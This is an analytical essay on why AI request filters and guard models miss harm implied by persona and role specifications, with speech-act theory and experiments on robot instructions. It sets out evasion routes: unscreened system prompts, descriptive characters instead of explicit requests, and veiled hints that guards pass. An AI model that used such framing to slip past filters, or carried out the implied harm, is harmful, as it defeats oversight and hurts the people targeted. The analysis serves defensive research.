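# Why filters that screen requests miss harm in persona and role specifications

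## What request filters read, and where role specifications enter

A request-screening filter is a program that reads text sent to an AI model and blocks or flags any that appears to contain a harmful request. It easily flags "How to make a bomb", but it would pass a persona specification such as this: "You are Victor, a debt collector with thirty years in the trade. You believe that people who fall behind on their payments have given up any claim to courtesy." The filter passes this text because neither sentence contains a request. A model that receives it may still write letters as Victor that treat people without courtesy, including some who are ill, frightened, or not in debt at all.

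A role specification is text that tells a model who it is, such as its name, job, traits, values or history. The character the model then plays is a persona. Most role specifications are harmless, and many are useful, for example to create a patient tutor for a tutoring service or a murderer for a detective game. They are hard to screen because filters are trained to look for requests, while models also act on descriptions. Similarly, a guest who hears that the room is cold may shut the window. Linguists call such a remark an indirect speech act.

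### How a guard model is built

Early filters matched keywords. The usual tool now is a guard model, a language model trained to do the screening. Meta released an influential one, Llama Guard, in December 2023, and the paper *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta built it.

The data for Llama Guard covers six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta took the opening human messages from conversations in Anthropic's research on harmlessness and had a Llama model write replies, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which attacks the company's own models, then labeled every message and every reply as safe or unsafe and gave the unsafe ones a category. This produced 13,997 pairs of messages and replies. A little over half of the messages were safe, and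 more than half of the unsafe ones involved criminal planning. Meta trained Llama Guard, a small version of Llama 2, on three quarters of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

The finished guard receives the category list, a conversation, and an instruction to assess one party's messages. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it adds the category. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as a score between 0 and 1.

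Inan and colleagues wanted operators to be able to shorten the list of categories. In some training examples, they therefore deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe", which trained the guard to disregard any harm not on the list. This is sensible engineering, because a company with its own policy has no use for a guard that applies extra rules. But it matters for personas, because the guard is designed to treat any text that fits no listed category as safe.

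The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a far larger dataset of 1.19 million examples, about two fifths of them prompts. Language models wrote many of the prompts. For each category, the team chose keywords, such as "TNT" for explosives, and had a model write prompts around them. The team also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't treat harmless words like "make" as warning signs. The pairing is a good remedy for that problem, but both prompts in each pair are requests, so they don't teach the guard to tell a dangerous character from a harmless one.

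Even among requests, the labels become unreliable near the boundary. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from the data behind another guard, WildGuard. They chose prompts that their own classifiers scored near the middle of the scale. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts.

A score is not yet a decision. The operator has to choose a threshold, τ, and the filter flags a text x when its score s(x) is at least τ. The flag rate is the share of texts of a given kind that the filter marks as harmful. The false-positive rate is the same share among harmless texts:

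false-positive rate at τ = (harmless texts with s(x) ≥ τ) ÷ (all harmless texts)

Lowering the threshold τ catches more harm but also stops more harmless messages, so a common procedure is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate and use the lowest threshold that stays within it. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, ran each of their guards over 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and set the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of them, or about 100. At that rate, a service that receives ten million harmless messages a day would stop 100,000 of them.

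The threshold depends on the harmless texts used to set it, so one set on ordinary chat is not guaranteed to work for role specifications. The same guard might block too many harmless specifications for fictional murderers and still pass Victor. A broader definition of harm does not always improve detection either. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", which operators can treat as unsafe (the strict setting) or as safe (the loose one). The strict setting gives high scores to a larger number of harmless texts, so the threshold may have to rise to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. Karne and Balaji point out that the strict setting can then flag fewer harmful texts.

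*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 guards on 79,331 texts. A Qwen guard had the highest recall, flagging 83.97% of the harmful texts. The test texts came from four existing datasets, narrowed to content such as violence, hate speech, threats and self-harm, so a guard's success on them is weak evidence of how it handles a character sketch.

### What the filters in use read

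*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten moderation systems and tabulated how much of a conversation each could process. Five examined messages one at a time, four examined the last turn, and Llama Guard judged the last message. Only general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted to act as moderators, processed the whole conversation.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested all of these systems on 68 real conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved and on 68 corrected versions. GPT-4o caught 61 of the bad conversations and raised 5 false alarms. OpenAI's moderation service caught 8 and raised none, while LLM Guard, a composite system, caught 52 but raised 35 false alarms. These counts are a better guide than the paper's false-positive rates, which divide false alarms by all flags. How much a system reads probably explains only part of the difference,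 since GPT-4o is also a much larger model and used the researchers' own list of hazards. The failures were also mostly in what chatbots said, and the test did not isolate role specifications.

The table is out of date. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), several deployed systems now process the conversation rather than isolated turns. Guards included in 2026 comparisons include Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner, IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's Nemotron guards and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Most assess a user's prompt, a model's response, or both, but they differ in how much surrounding text they consider.

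Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama Guard 4. The template has roles for the user and the assistant but no slot for a system prompt, the standing text that whoever configures a model places before a conversation. It lists 14 categories of harm and instructs the guard to judge "ONLY THE LAST" message from the party under assessment, with earlier messages as context. If a user introduces Victor in an opening message, the guard can judge that message when it arrives, but ten messages later it is judging the user's latest message.

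Qwen3Guard works in much the same way, using the dialogue as context to classify the user's latest query or the assistant's response. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* takes a conversation and rates the user's message and the agent's reply separately. Length is no longer much of an obstacle. OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* lists a limit of up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a novel, for a newer NVIDIA guard.

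Gpt-oss-safeguard departs furthest from the pattern because it has no fixed list of harms. The developer writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether a text violates it. The text may be a user message, a reply or a whole chat, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. A developer could therefore write a policy about personas. This approach is slower, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for cases where speed matters less than good labels with reasons attached.

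Other work concerns agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a code editor. *AgentDoG* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) argues that Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard mainly judge the final turn of a chat, so they miss harm done earlier when the last message is innocuous. The paper's own guard reads the full record of an agent's actions and its tools' outputs.

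### Where role specifications enter

A user can type a role specification into the chat, and a request filter will then normally see it. There are four other places to look:

- System prompts, where a company tells the model what sort of assistant it is to be.
- Custom chatbots, which members of the public create by describing a character; the service passes the description to the model as standing text.
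- Files that configure agents. An agent loads them when it starts work, and they can set out its temperament and aims along with its task.
- Training examples, from which a model can learn who it is before anyone talks to it.

Whether a filter checks the system prompt depends on the product and often on a setting. Microsoft's default filter for chat models checks the latest "user" content for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the filter skips the system prompt unless the developer wraps it in a special field, as AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains. Amazon also offers other ways to check it. AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* describes a choice between selective and comprehensive checking of system prompts for filters that an organisation enforces on its developers. AWS's *Concepts* describes a checking interface that accepts a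 system instruction followed by a user's message.

Gateways, the programs that pass traffic between an application and a model, add their own rules about what a filter reads. One setting in API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* removes system and developer messages before the text goes to moderation, but a request guard in agentgateway reads the system prompt. Two companies can therefore use the same filter and differ on whether it checks a persona written in the system prompt.

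Skipping the system prompt is understandable because the company that installed the filter usually writes that prompt, and it is worried about its users, not itself. This reasoning fails for custom chatbots, where someone outside the company supplies the description used in the system prompt. A filter that reads only user messages will miss that description unless the service screens it separately, for instance when it is submitted.

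Agent files can reach the model in the system prompt or when the agent opens them with a tool. Bedrock's filter checks neither by default, because AWS excludes tool results, tool definitions and unmarked system prompts from evaluation. An answer on Microsoft's support pages lists four checkpoints for the company's agent filters: user input, tool calls, tool responses and model output. A role specification that arrives through a tool would be checked as a tool response, but the list does not include the system prompt.

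Training examples never pass through a request filter, because the filter screens what users send to the finished model. A developer can run a guard over the training data separately, but the guard has the same difficulty there as with any other description that requests nothing.

### Definitions that leave personas out

A filter that receives a role specification can still miss the harm in it if its definition of harm excludes such text. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) makes this exclusion explicit in its scheme for marking the harmful parts of prompts. The scheme was written to study where a model directs its attention, not to train a filter, but a filter's designer could easily adopt the same distinction.

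Under the scheme, a harmful directive is a clause that commands the model to produce or do something harmful, in the imperative or an equivalent form. Purely descriptive statements never count on their own. Clauses that grant the model permission do not count either, nor do role-play instructions, even in the imperative. In doubtful cases, the test is whether removing the phrase would directly reduce the harmfulness of the request. Anything neither harmful nor figurative is classed as neutral framing, which explicitly includes setting up a persona.

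The rule is reasonable for the prompts in that study, since each contained a harmful request with a persona wrapped around it. But the test requires a request that could become less harmful, and Victor's case has none, so the rule treats both sentences as neutral framing.

Production guards reach a similar result with less explicit rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* limits its category for jailbreaks, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, to content that "explicitly attempts to override" the system prompt or the model's conditioning. A role specification that is itself the system prompt doesn't override it, so it falls outside this category. Meta's categories are mostly kinds of content that a model should not create, and a debt collector's opinion of debtors is hard to place among them. Even *AgentDoG*, which takes a much wider view of an agent's conduct, has no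 entry for the agent's own role specification. It sorts the sources of risk into user input, observations of the environment, external tools and the agent's internal failures.

A filter can miss Victor for two reasons. The operator's software may have sent it only the user's latest message, or the filter may have received the full text and classified it as harmless. Anyone reading a flag rate should know which of these happened. If the system prompt never reached the filter, the absence of flags reflects only how the software was set up, and changing the settings may fix it. If the filter had the full text and still flagged nothing, the cause is what it was trained to detect, which is much harder to fix. Karne and Balaji's experiment on robots shows the second problem. Their guards received each instruction whole, including the story explaining why someone wanted the task done, and passed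 nearly all the instructions whose harm was only implied, although human annotators recognised the harm in most of them.

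## How a description can work as an instruction

Readers constantly recognise things that a text doesn't state, as the annotators of the robot instructions did. Philosophers of language have explained in some detail how readers do this, and their account also explains how a description, such as a role specification, can get someone to act.

Suppose a company's system prompt says, "You are Rex, a debt collector who always gets paid." A user then types, "Write to Mrs Lee, who is two months behind." The company has described a character and the user has asked for a letter. Neither has asked for a threat, but few readers would be surprised if the letter hinted at one.

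### Doing things with words

The modern theory begins with J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words*, a set of lectures published in 1962. Austin first separated sentences that report facts from sentences that do things. Saying "I promise to pay" makes a promise, while saying "It is raining" seems only to describe the weather. He then argued that this division fails, because describing the weather is also something a speaker does. Every utterance has an illocutionary force, which is what the speaker does in saying it, such as asserting, ordering or appointing.

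Words alone don't show what a speaker is using them to do. Someone who says "There is a bull in the field" may be giving a warning or just admiring the view. A walker halfway over the gate can tell which from the circumstances, but a filter has the words and usually much less information about the circumstances.

John Searle, an American philosopher who studied under Austin, sorted these acts by their purpose. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, arrived at five classes:

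- Representatives commit the speaker to something being true: "Mrs Lee is two months behind."
- Directives are attempts to get the hearer to do something: "Write to Mrs Lee."
- Commissives commit the speaker to a future action: "I will call on Friday."
- Expressives convey a feeling about something: "I'm sorry for the delay."
- Declarations change the facts: "You're fired."

The classes also differ in how words and world are supposed to match. Searle borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops with a list from his wife while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical. If both say "bacon" but the man took pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word. The shopper can't correct his that way, because his job was to make the shopping fit the list. A representative is like the detective's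 list, and a directive is like the shopper's.

### What "You are Rex" does

"You are Rex, a debt collector who always gets paid" has the form of a representative, a speech act that describes how things are, but its author is using it to tell the model to play Rex. As a description it is false, since the model is not a debt collector, yet the author is neither mistaken nor lying. A model that replied "No, I'm not" would have misunderstood the instruction.

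The shopping-list test gives a better answer. Suppose Rex's letters are weak and apologetic, and nobody pays. If the sentence were a report, the author would correct it to say that Rex is a debt collector who seldom gets paid. In practice, the author would complain about the letters, because the model's conduct is supposed to match the sentence, as it would a directive.

A directive can take the form of a statement. *Lewis*, an MIT course handout, lists both "Shut the door" and "You will shut the door" as forms an order can take. In Searle's scheme, however, the content of a directive is always a future action by the hearer, and "You are Rex" does not name one. The nearest paraphrase is "Act as Rex would", which does not specify what Rex would do.

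A declaration such as "You're fired" also looks like a report, but it ends the job when the right person says it. Searle noticed that appointing someone and describing someone can look alike grammatically. "I appoint you chairman" has the same underlying structure as "I call him a liar", namely a speaker, a verb, a person and a description of that person.

Most declarations work only if the speaker holds the right position in an institution, so a passer-by can't appoint a chairman. Whoever writes a system prompt holds something like such a position, because developers train models to give that text authority over the conversation that follows. Searle exempts declarations about language itself, such as naming, from the need for an institution, so a user with no special standing can still name a character Rex.

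"You are Rex, a debt collector" works well enough as an appointment, but "who always gets paid" sets a standard for the model to live up to. An appointment can't make that part true, just as a board can appoint a chairman but can't make that person win every vote. The most plausible reading is that the author appoints the model to a role and thereby tells it to behave as the holder of that role would. In Searle's scheme, one speech act can be both a declaration and a directive. Passing a law, for instance, creates the law and also directs people to obey it.

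### How hearers get from the words to the request

Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979, first published in 1975) examines how an utterance's form can differ from its force. An indirect speech act performs one act by way of another. For example, a speaker who says "I want you to do it" means the statement, but makes it mainly as a request.

The explanation rests on what has to be in place for a request to make sense. University of Mosul's *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts* (2025), a teaching text, sets out Searle's four conditions for "Can you pass the salt?":

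- The hearer is able to pass the salt.
- The speaker wants the hearer to pass it.
- The speaker is talking about something the hearer will do in the future.
- The utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

A speaker can bring the whole request to mind by mentioning one of these conditions, such as the hearer's ability ("Can you pass the salt?") or the speaker's wish ("I'd like the salt").

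Searle spelled out the hearer's reasoning in ten steps, roughly as follows. She has asked whether I can pass the salt. I assume she has a purpose in asking. Nothing about a dinner suggests that she is interested in my physical abilities, and she can already see that I'm able to reach the salt. So she probably wants more than an answer. A request to pass the salt makes sense only if I can pass it, and people at dinner often want salt, so she is probably asking me to pass it.

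The conclusion needs the word "probably" because the hearer has found only the most likely purpose. A doctor testing the movement in a patient's shoulder, for example, might mean the question literally.

The assumption that the speaker has a purpose comes from another philosopher, Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate by saying things that are true, relevant, clear and about as informative as the occasion requires. When a remark seems to fall short, hearers look for what else the speaker could mean. In one of Grice's examples, a man standing by a car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the remark would be useless if it were shut. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. The speaker can cancel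 it without contradiction, here by adding "but it may be closed".

Hearers also fill in what a speaker takes for granted. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis gives the example "All Fred's children are asleep". A hearer who didn't know that Fred had children will normally accept that he does and carry on. Lewis called this accommodation and contrasted it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, doesn't change the count. In conversation, acting as if something were settled often settles it, provided nobody objects.

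"Write to Mrs Lee, who is two months behind" assumes that Mrs Lee owed payments and that collecting them is Rex's job. A model that writes the letter without comment is acting on both assumptions. If the company has the wrong Mrs Lee, the letter goes to someone who owes nothing.

Accommodation has limits. The MIT handout raises the question of whether hearers will give up beliefs they already hold, rather than just fill a gap. A model has no prior information about Mrs Lee, so that gap is easy to fill. But it may have learned in training that it is an AI assistant, which conflicts with being Rex. Treating Rex as a part to play removes the conflict, since an actor can play a debt collector without believing that he is one.

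### From Rex to the letter

With these tools, a reader can get from the two sentences to a threatening letter in six steps:

1. Taken literally, the system prompt reports that the reader is a debt collector named Rex who always gets paid. There is nothing to do yet.
2. The report is plainly false, and the author knows that. Assuming the author has some purpose, the sentence must be assigning a role.
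3. The user asks for a letter to Mrs Lee but doesn't say what it is for. A debt collector writes to people who are behind in order to get their money, so the letter should ask for payment.
4. The author could have written "You are Rex, a debt collector" and stopped. Adding "who always gets paid" is relevant only if it should affect how Rex works.
5. Anyone can collect from people who are willing and able to pay. A collector who always succeeds must also succeed with the others, so the letter should be one that is hard to ignore.
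6. In films and novels, and sometimes in life, collectors with a record like that frighten people. The letter should therefore contain a threat.

Most readers would accept the first four steps. The fifth is reasonable but loose, since a letter can be hard to ignore because it is clear and offers a fair payment plan. The sixth depends on a stereotype, and a cautious reader would stop before it. The two sentences invite a threat but don't request one, so a model that also stopped there and wrote a firm, polite letter would not have disobeyed anyone.

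The invitation comes from the description of Rex and the request together. On its own, "Write to Mrs Lee, who is two months behind" is an ordinary office task, and the description alone gives Rex nobody to write to. If Rex were replaced with "a debt adviser whose clients always get back on their feet", the same request should produce an offer of help. A reader therefore needs both sentences to tell a likely threat from an offer of help.

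### Whether the hearer needs a mind

This theory describes people talking to people. In Searle's account, the speaker intends the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention, and a language model may not recognise anything. Searle argued in 1980 that computers don't understand language. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters and produces sensible answers without understanding a word. If models are like that man, it seems wrong to explain their behaviour by saying they work out what an author meant.

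Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, agrees that theories in Grice's tradition rely on assumptions about humans that fit predictive systems badly. But he reports a reply by Reto Gubelmann, who argues that the meaning of an utterance depends on how a community uses language. These habits appear in the text that models learn from, so a model can pick them up whether or not it has a mind.

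Gubelmann's reply is enough for the problem of filtering. The author and Mrs Lee both have minds, so the author can mean something by describing Rex, and a letter can frighten Mrs Lee. The system only has to produce the letter that a person would have written after drawing the inference.

The objection does rule out the claim that Searle's ten steps describe what happens inside a model. A model may have learned from crime fiction that tough debt collectors write menacing letters, and may reproduce that pattern without reasoning about the author's purpose. For Rex, the result would be the same either way. It might differ for a character with no tradition of stories behind it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, judged that researchers had not yet adequately tested models' grasp of implied meaning.

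Gvoždiak prefers a version of the theory that treats interpretation as a matter of probability, known as the Rational Speech Act framework. Its central idea is that a listener asks which meaning would have made the speaker likely to choose these words:

P(meaning | words) is proportional to P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

Suppose 1,000 people write specifications for a debt collector persona, and 100 of them want it to intimidate people. Half of those 100 write "always gets paid", and so do 5% of the other 900. The phrase then appears in 95 specifications, 50 by authors who want intimidation and 45 by authors who don't, so it raises the probability of a harmful purpose from 10% to about 53%. A program can do this calculation without understanding anything. The phrase is evidence of a harmful purpose, but a filter that flagged every specification containing it would be wrong almost half the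 time.

### Why people hint

An author who wants a threatening letter could ask for one directly, but people with something to hide often prefer to hint. *The Logic of Indirect Speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains why, using the example of a driver who wants to bribe a police officer to avoid a ticket. Some officers would accept, but an honest one might arrest the driver for trying. A veiled bribe suits the driver because a corrupt officer will recognize it, but an honest one can't prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

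The reasoning is easy to set out as a comparison of costs. Let b be the cost of the bribe, t the cost of the ticket and a the cost of an arrest, with b smaller than t and t smaller than a. Let p be the probability that the officer is corrupt. If hints work perfectly, the driver's expected costs are:

- Saying nothing: t
- Offering an open bribe: p × b + (1 − p) × a
- Offering a veiled bribe: p × b + (1 − p) × t

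Suppose a driver faces a $100 ticket, a bribe costs $50, an arrest costs the equivalent of $1,000, and one officer in five is corrupt. On average, saying nothing costs the driver $100, offering a bribe openly costs $810, and hinting at one costs $90. Hinting is cheapest whenever the driver is unsure whether the officer is corrupt.

Real hints are less reliable. If a corrupt officer catches the hint with probability d, and an honest officer makes an arrest anyway with probability e, the veiled bribe beats silence only when

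p × d × (t − b) > (1 − p) × e × (a − t)

In the example, even if every corrupt officer catches the hint, a 2% risk of arrest by an honest one is enough to make silence the better choice. The hint is worth making only if the driver can credibly deny it.

Like the honest officer, a request filter in effect needs strong proof before it acts if its operator has set the threshold so that it seldom stops harmless text. An author who wants threats and expects the filter to stop an open request then has a reason to describe a threatening character instead. The comparison is imperfect, because a blocked message usually has much milder consequences than an arrest. These lower stakes give the author less reason to hint, but they also mean the author loses little if an attempt fails.

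How well a denial works depends on the hint. *Communication and deniability*, a study of how people react to denials, starts from the observation that some are far more credible than others. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* describes vagueness as a loophole, because a speaker who is challenged can withdraw the meaning and protect both their reputation and the relationship. Rex's author can credibly explain "always gets paid" by saying "I only meant that he's persistent."

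It would also be true for many authors. The owner of a small firm might write that line to get confident letters, and a novelist might want a colourful minor character. The payoff argument explains why a schemer might choose a description, but choosing one doesn't prove that someone was scheming. Mrs Lee may receive the same letter in either case, so a filter that detected only bad intentions would still miss some of the harm.

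### How much ordinary prompts leave unsaid

People also leave things unsaid to save effort. Šekrst and Karlić (2026) studied this in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, using 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. They focused on ordinary users with no training in writing prompts.

Their coding scheme first separates directives from greetings, thanks and other social messages. A directive counts as direct if it contains an imperative ("Translate the song"), an explicit verb of asking ("I ask you to translate the song") or a question seeking information ("Who wrote this song?"). Indirect directives include statements of need ("I need this song translated"), questions such as "Can you translate this song?", fragments, and material that the user pastes in without an instruction. For requests to perform a task, the scheme also records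 whether the user names the action ("Translate") or leaves the model to infer it ("Here's the song").

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the prompts, GPT 5.5 made a second pass, and Šekrst and Karlić checked the labels and corrected them where necessary. Several of the changes were large:

| What the users did | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used an imperative (share of all directives) | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Made the request indirectly (share of all directives) | 34.3% | 41.7% |
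| Asked "Can you…?" or similar (share of indirect directives) | 24.8% | 12.4% |
| Sent a fragment or bare material (share of indirect directives) | 23.8% | 40.0% |
| Left the action implicit (share of task requests) | 37.1% | 52.0% |

The largest shift in the study's main comparison, 14.9 percentage points, was towards leaving the action implicit. Part of it comes from mid-conversation replies, such as "Try again", that depend on earlier messages. Among opening prompts alone, the shift was 12.2 points, and most opening prompts still named the action in 2025.

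Šekrst and Karlić doubt that politeness explains the trend, because a chatbot has no feelings to protect and polite wording became rarer over the same period. They suggest that users have learned how much a model can infer and now leave more for it to infer. That is plausible, but a change in who was using ChatGPT could also explain the data. Publicly shared conversations may also differ from private ones, and the researchers did not calculate how often their human coders agreed, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

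The scheme has no category for assigning a role. If "You are Rex, a debt collector who always gets paid" were a complete message, the closest fit would be an indirect directive in the form of a statement, with the action left implicit. If the user put both Rex sentences into one message, the whole prompt would count as direct, because the coding rules require only one imperative and "Write" is one. The prompt would also count as explicit, because "Write" names the action. The figures would therefore not show that the prompt included a description of Rex.

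This is a sensible way to study how people ask for things, and Šekrst and Karlić leave system prompts to later work. They also note that technically minded users tend instead to write long, explicit prompts that often include role specifications. The study therefore does not estimate how common personas are, and it did not measure harm or the performance of any filter. It does show that chatbots now routinely infer actions that their users leave unstated. A filter that looks for a named action will find none in about half of the task requests in the 2025 sample, and nearly all of those requests are presumably harmless.

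### Implied requests, standing permissions and dispositions

Harmful text that doesn't openly ask for harm comes in several forms, and they demand different inferences from a reader.

An implied request is text from which a human reader infers a particular harmful act or purpose that the author has not stated. Suppose the user tells Rex to mention in the letter that he knows which school Mrs Lee's children attend. Taken literally, this is only an instruction to include a true remark about a school, but the remark has no innocent purpose in a letter about money, so the reader infers that it is a threat. This inference resembles the one about the salt. The reader needs some knowledge of how people frighten each other, but everything else is in the text, which implies one definite act.

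A standing permission directs the model to set its own judgement aside without naming any act, as in "Rex leaves questions of right and wrong to his clients." Searle points out that permitting someone to do something removes an existing restriction and is not really an attempt to get them to do it. The reader therefore has no act to identify, and has to ask which restrictions the text removes and what the model might do later without them.

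Lewis shows why that is hard to answer. He imagines a master and a slave who both accept that the master controls the slave. When the master says that an action is permissible, the boundary of what is permissible moves to make the statement true. If the master says only that some actions in a group are now permissible, the rule does not settle how far the boundary moves. Lewis suggests that the actions that were closest to being permissible might become so. A sentence that frees Rex from moral questions is even vaguer, because it might excuse a brusque tone or it might excuse threats. The boundary also moves only for a speaker who has the authority to move it, and a company that deploys a model can relax some of the model's restrictions but not others.

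A disposition is text that gives the model traits or values from which harm follows only in some situations. "Always gets paid" is one, and so is Victor's belief that people in debt have given up any claim to courtesy. To judge a disposition, a reader has to imagine the situations the character will meet, how likely each one is and what the character would do in it. In symbols, the expected harm of a role specification r is

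H(r) = the sum, over all situations s, of P(s) × h(r, s)

where P(s) is the probability of a situation and h(r, s) is the harm the model would do there in that role. If 950 of the 1,000 people Rex writes to simply forgot a payment, a polite reminder will satisfy his record and nobody suffers. The other 50 have lost their jobs or dispute the debt, and they are the ones he might threaten. None of them appears in the description. The same trait would be harmless in a detective game, where the debtors are fictional too, so a reader also needs to know where the model will be working.

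One text can belong to more than one of these kinds, and adding a sentence can move it from one to another. Rex's description on its own is a disposition. The message about Mrs Lee adds a situation, and a further detail, such as the loss of her job, would make a threat easier to foresee. The combination is an implied request if human readers infer the same harmful act from it, which researchers can test by showing people the text and asking them what it is for.

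## Robot instructions with a stated or implied purpose

Karne and Balaji gave people and guard models the same set of instructions for a kitchen robot. Each instruction was for an ordinary action, such as turning on a stove. Any harm lay in the speaker's reason for the request, and the researchers varied how openly the speaker stated that reason.

Filters matter more for robots because the models that drive them can't refuse. A vision-language-action model takes in a camera image and a sentence and outputs only movements, so if a harmful instruction gets past the filter, the robot tries to carry it out.

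### The design

The experiment used a simulated kitchen and five tasks: turning on the stove, putting a bowl on it, putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, putting cream cheese in a bowl, and moving a plate. For each task, Claude Opus 5 wrote 15 harmful reasons and phrased each one at three levels of openness, with a harmless control to match. In one set, the speaker wants the cream cheese in the bowl so that it will make a dog ill:

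- In the blunt version, the speaker announces this aim.
- In the direct version, the speaker states as fact that the dog eats from the bowl and that rich dairy food makes dogs ill, but doesn't call this the aim.
- In the implied version, the speaker talks about the dog and leaves the listener to make the connection.
- In the control, someone is making a bagel spread for a book club.

All four versions contain the same request word for word and are about equally long. Two language models checked each set. A reason passed only if both models agreed that the intended harm stayed the same, that each version was clearly more open than the last, and that the harm depended on the robot's task. Of the 75 reasons, 51 passed.

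Two people then labelled a sample of 200 instructions, 50 of each version, without knowing which version they were reading. They judged that the speaker intended harm in 82% of the implied instructions and 10% of the controls. The two agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

### What the guards flagged

The main test used Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, each set to flag 1% of ordinary chat messages. The table shows the share of instructions that each guard flagged and the share that the annotators judged harmful.

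| | Blunt | Direct | Implied | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 100% | 96% | 82% | 10% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, Llama Guard's categories | 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, WildGuard's categories | 76% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

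Each version had only 51 instructions, so a guard that flagged none of them could still have a true flag rate of up to 7%. But the gap between the implied and blunt versions is far too large to be due to chance.

The guards' definitions of harm can't explain it either, because the guards flagged nearly all the same reasons when the speaker was blunt.

Karne and Balaji tested gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. They gave it two policies based on the categories of Llama Guard and WildGuard, both built for chat. Despite this reasoning, it flagged at most one of the 51 implied instructions, and it caught fewer of the blunt ones than the other guards did. Its scores cluster so closely below 1 that small variations between runs can change a verdict, so the researchers ran it three times and took the majority verdict. A policy that told the model to consider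 what the robot's action would lead to might work better, but they didn't test one.

The robot itself provided no second check. One of the two robot models, π0.5, completed the task in 97% of control runs and in 95% to 97% of runs with a harmful purpose. Karne and Balaji count an instruction as leaked when the guard does not flag it and the robot completes the task. Across the three main guards, 87% to 95% of runs with an implied purpose leaked, compared with 3% to 11% of runs with a bluntly stated one.

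The other robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of its 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, even when the reason was harmless. It completed the tasks 19 times out of 20 when the instruction gave no reason. Its training had paired each task with one fixed instruction, and it couldn't handle a sentence of explanation. Without these controls, its failures would have looked like good judgement, and it would have seemed much safer than the first model.

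Robots can be just as insensitive to danger that comes from the objects involved. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained robot models only on safe tasks and found that the models also got better at dangerous tasks requiring the same movements, such as inserting something into a power socket instead of a harmless slot.

### How much a new threshold helps

A threshold based on chat may be wrong for robot instructions. To check this, Karne and Balaji first measured how well each guard's scores ranked the instructions, regardless of threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

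The guards flagged at most a third of the direct instructions, mainly because the threshold was too high. Their scores separated harmful instructions from controls almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00. On the implied instructions, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96, so some guards also ranked those poorly against controls.

The researchers then set new thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions from another dataset, ASIMOV. The next table shows the share of implied-purpose runs that leaked as the researchers loosened each threshold. Its last column shows how many of the 51 controls the guard flagged at the loosest setting.

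| False-positive rate on the 71 harmless instructions | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 9.9% | Controls flagged at 9.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75% | 70% | 65% | 62% | 2 |
| WildGuard | 58% | 50% | 33% | 13% | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 90% | 61% | 54% | 33% | 13 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 81% | 73% | 50% | 36% | 0 |

Recalibration helped, but most of the guards had to flag about 10% of the harmless instructions before they missed fewer than half of the implied cases. Llama Guard 3 still missed 62% at that rate. These figures are imprecise because a false-positive rate of 1.4% is just one of 71 harmless instructions. Qwen3Guard's 90% in the first column, for example, has a confidence interval from 44% to 98%.

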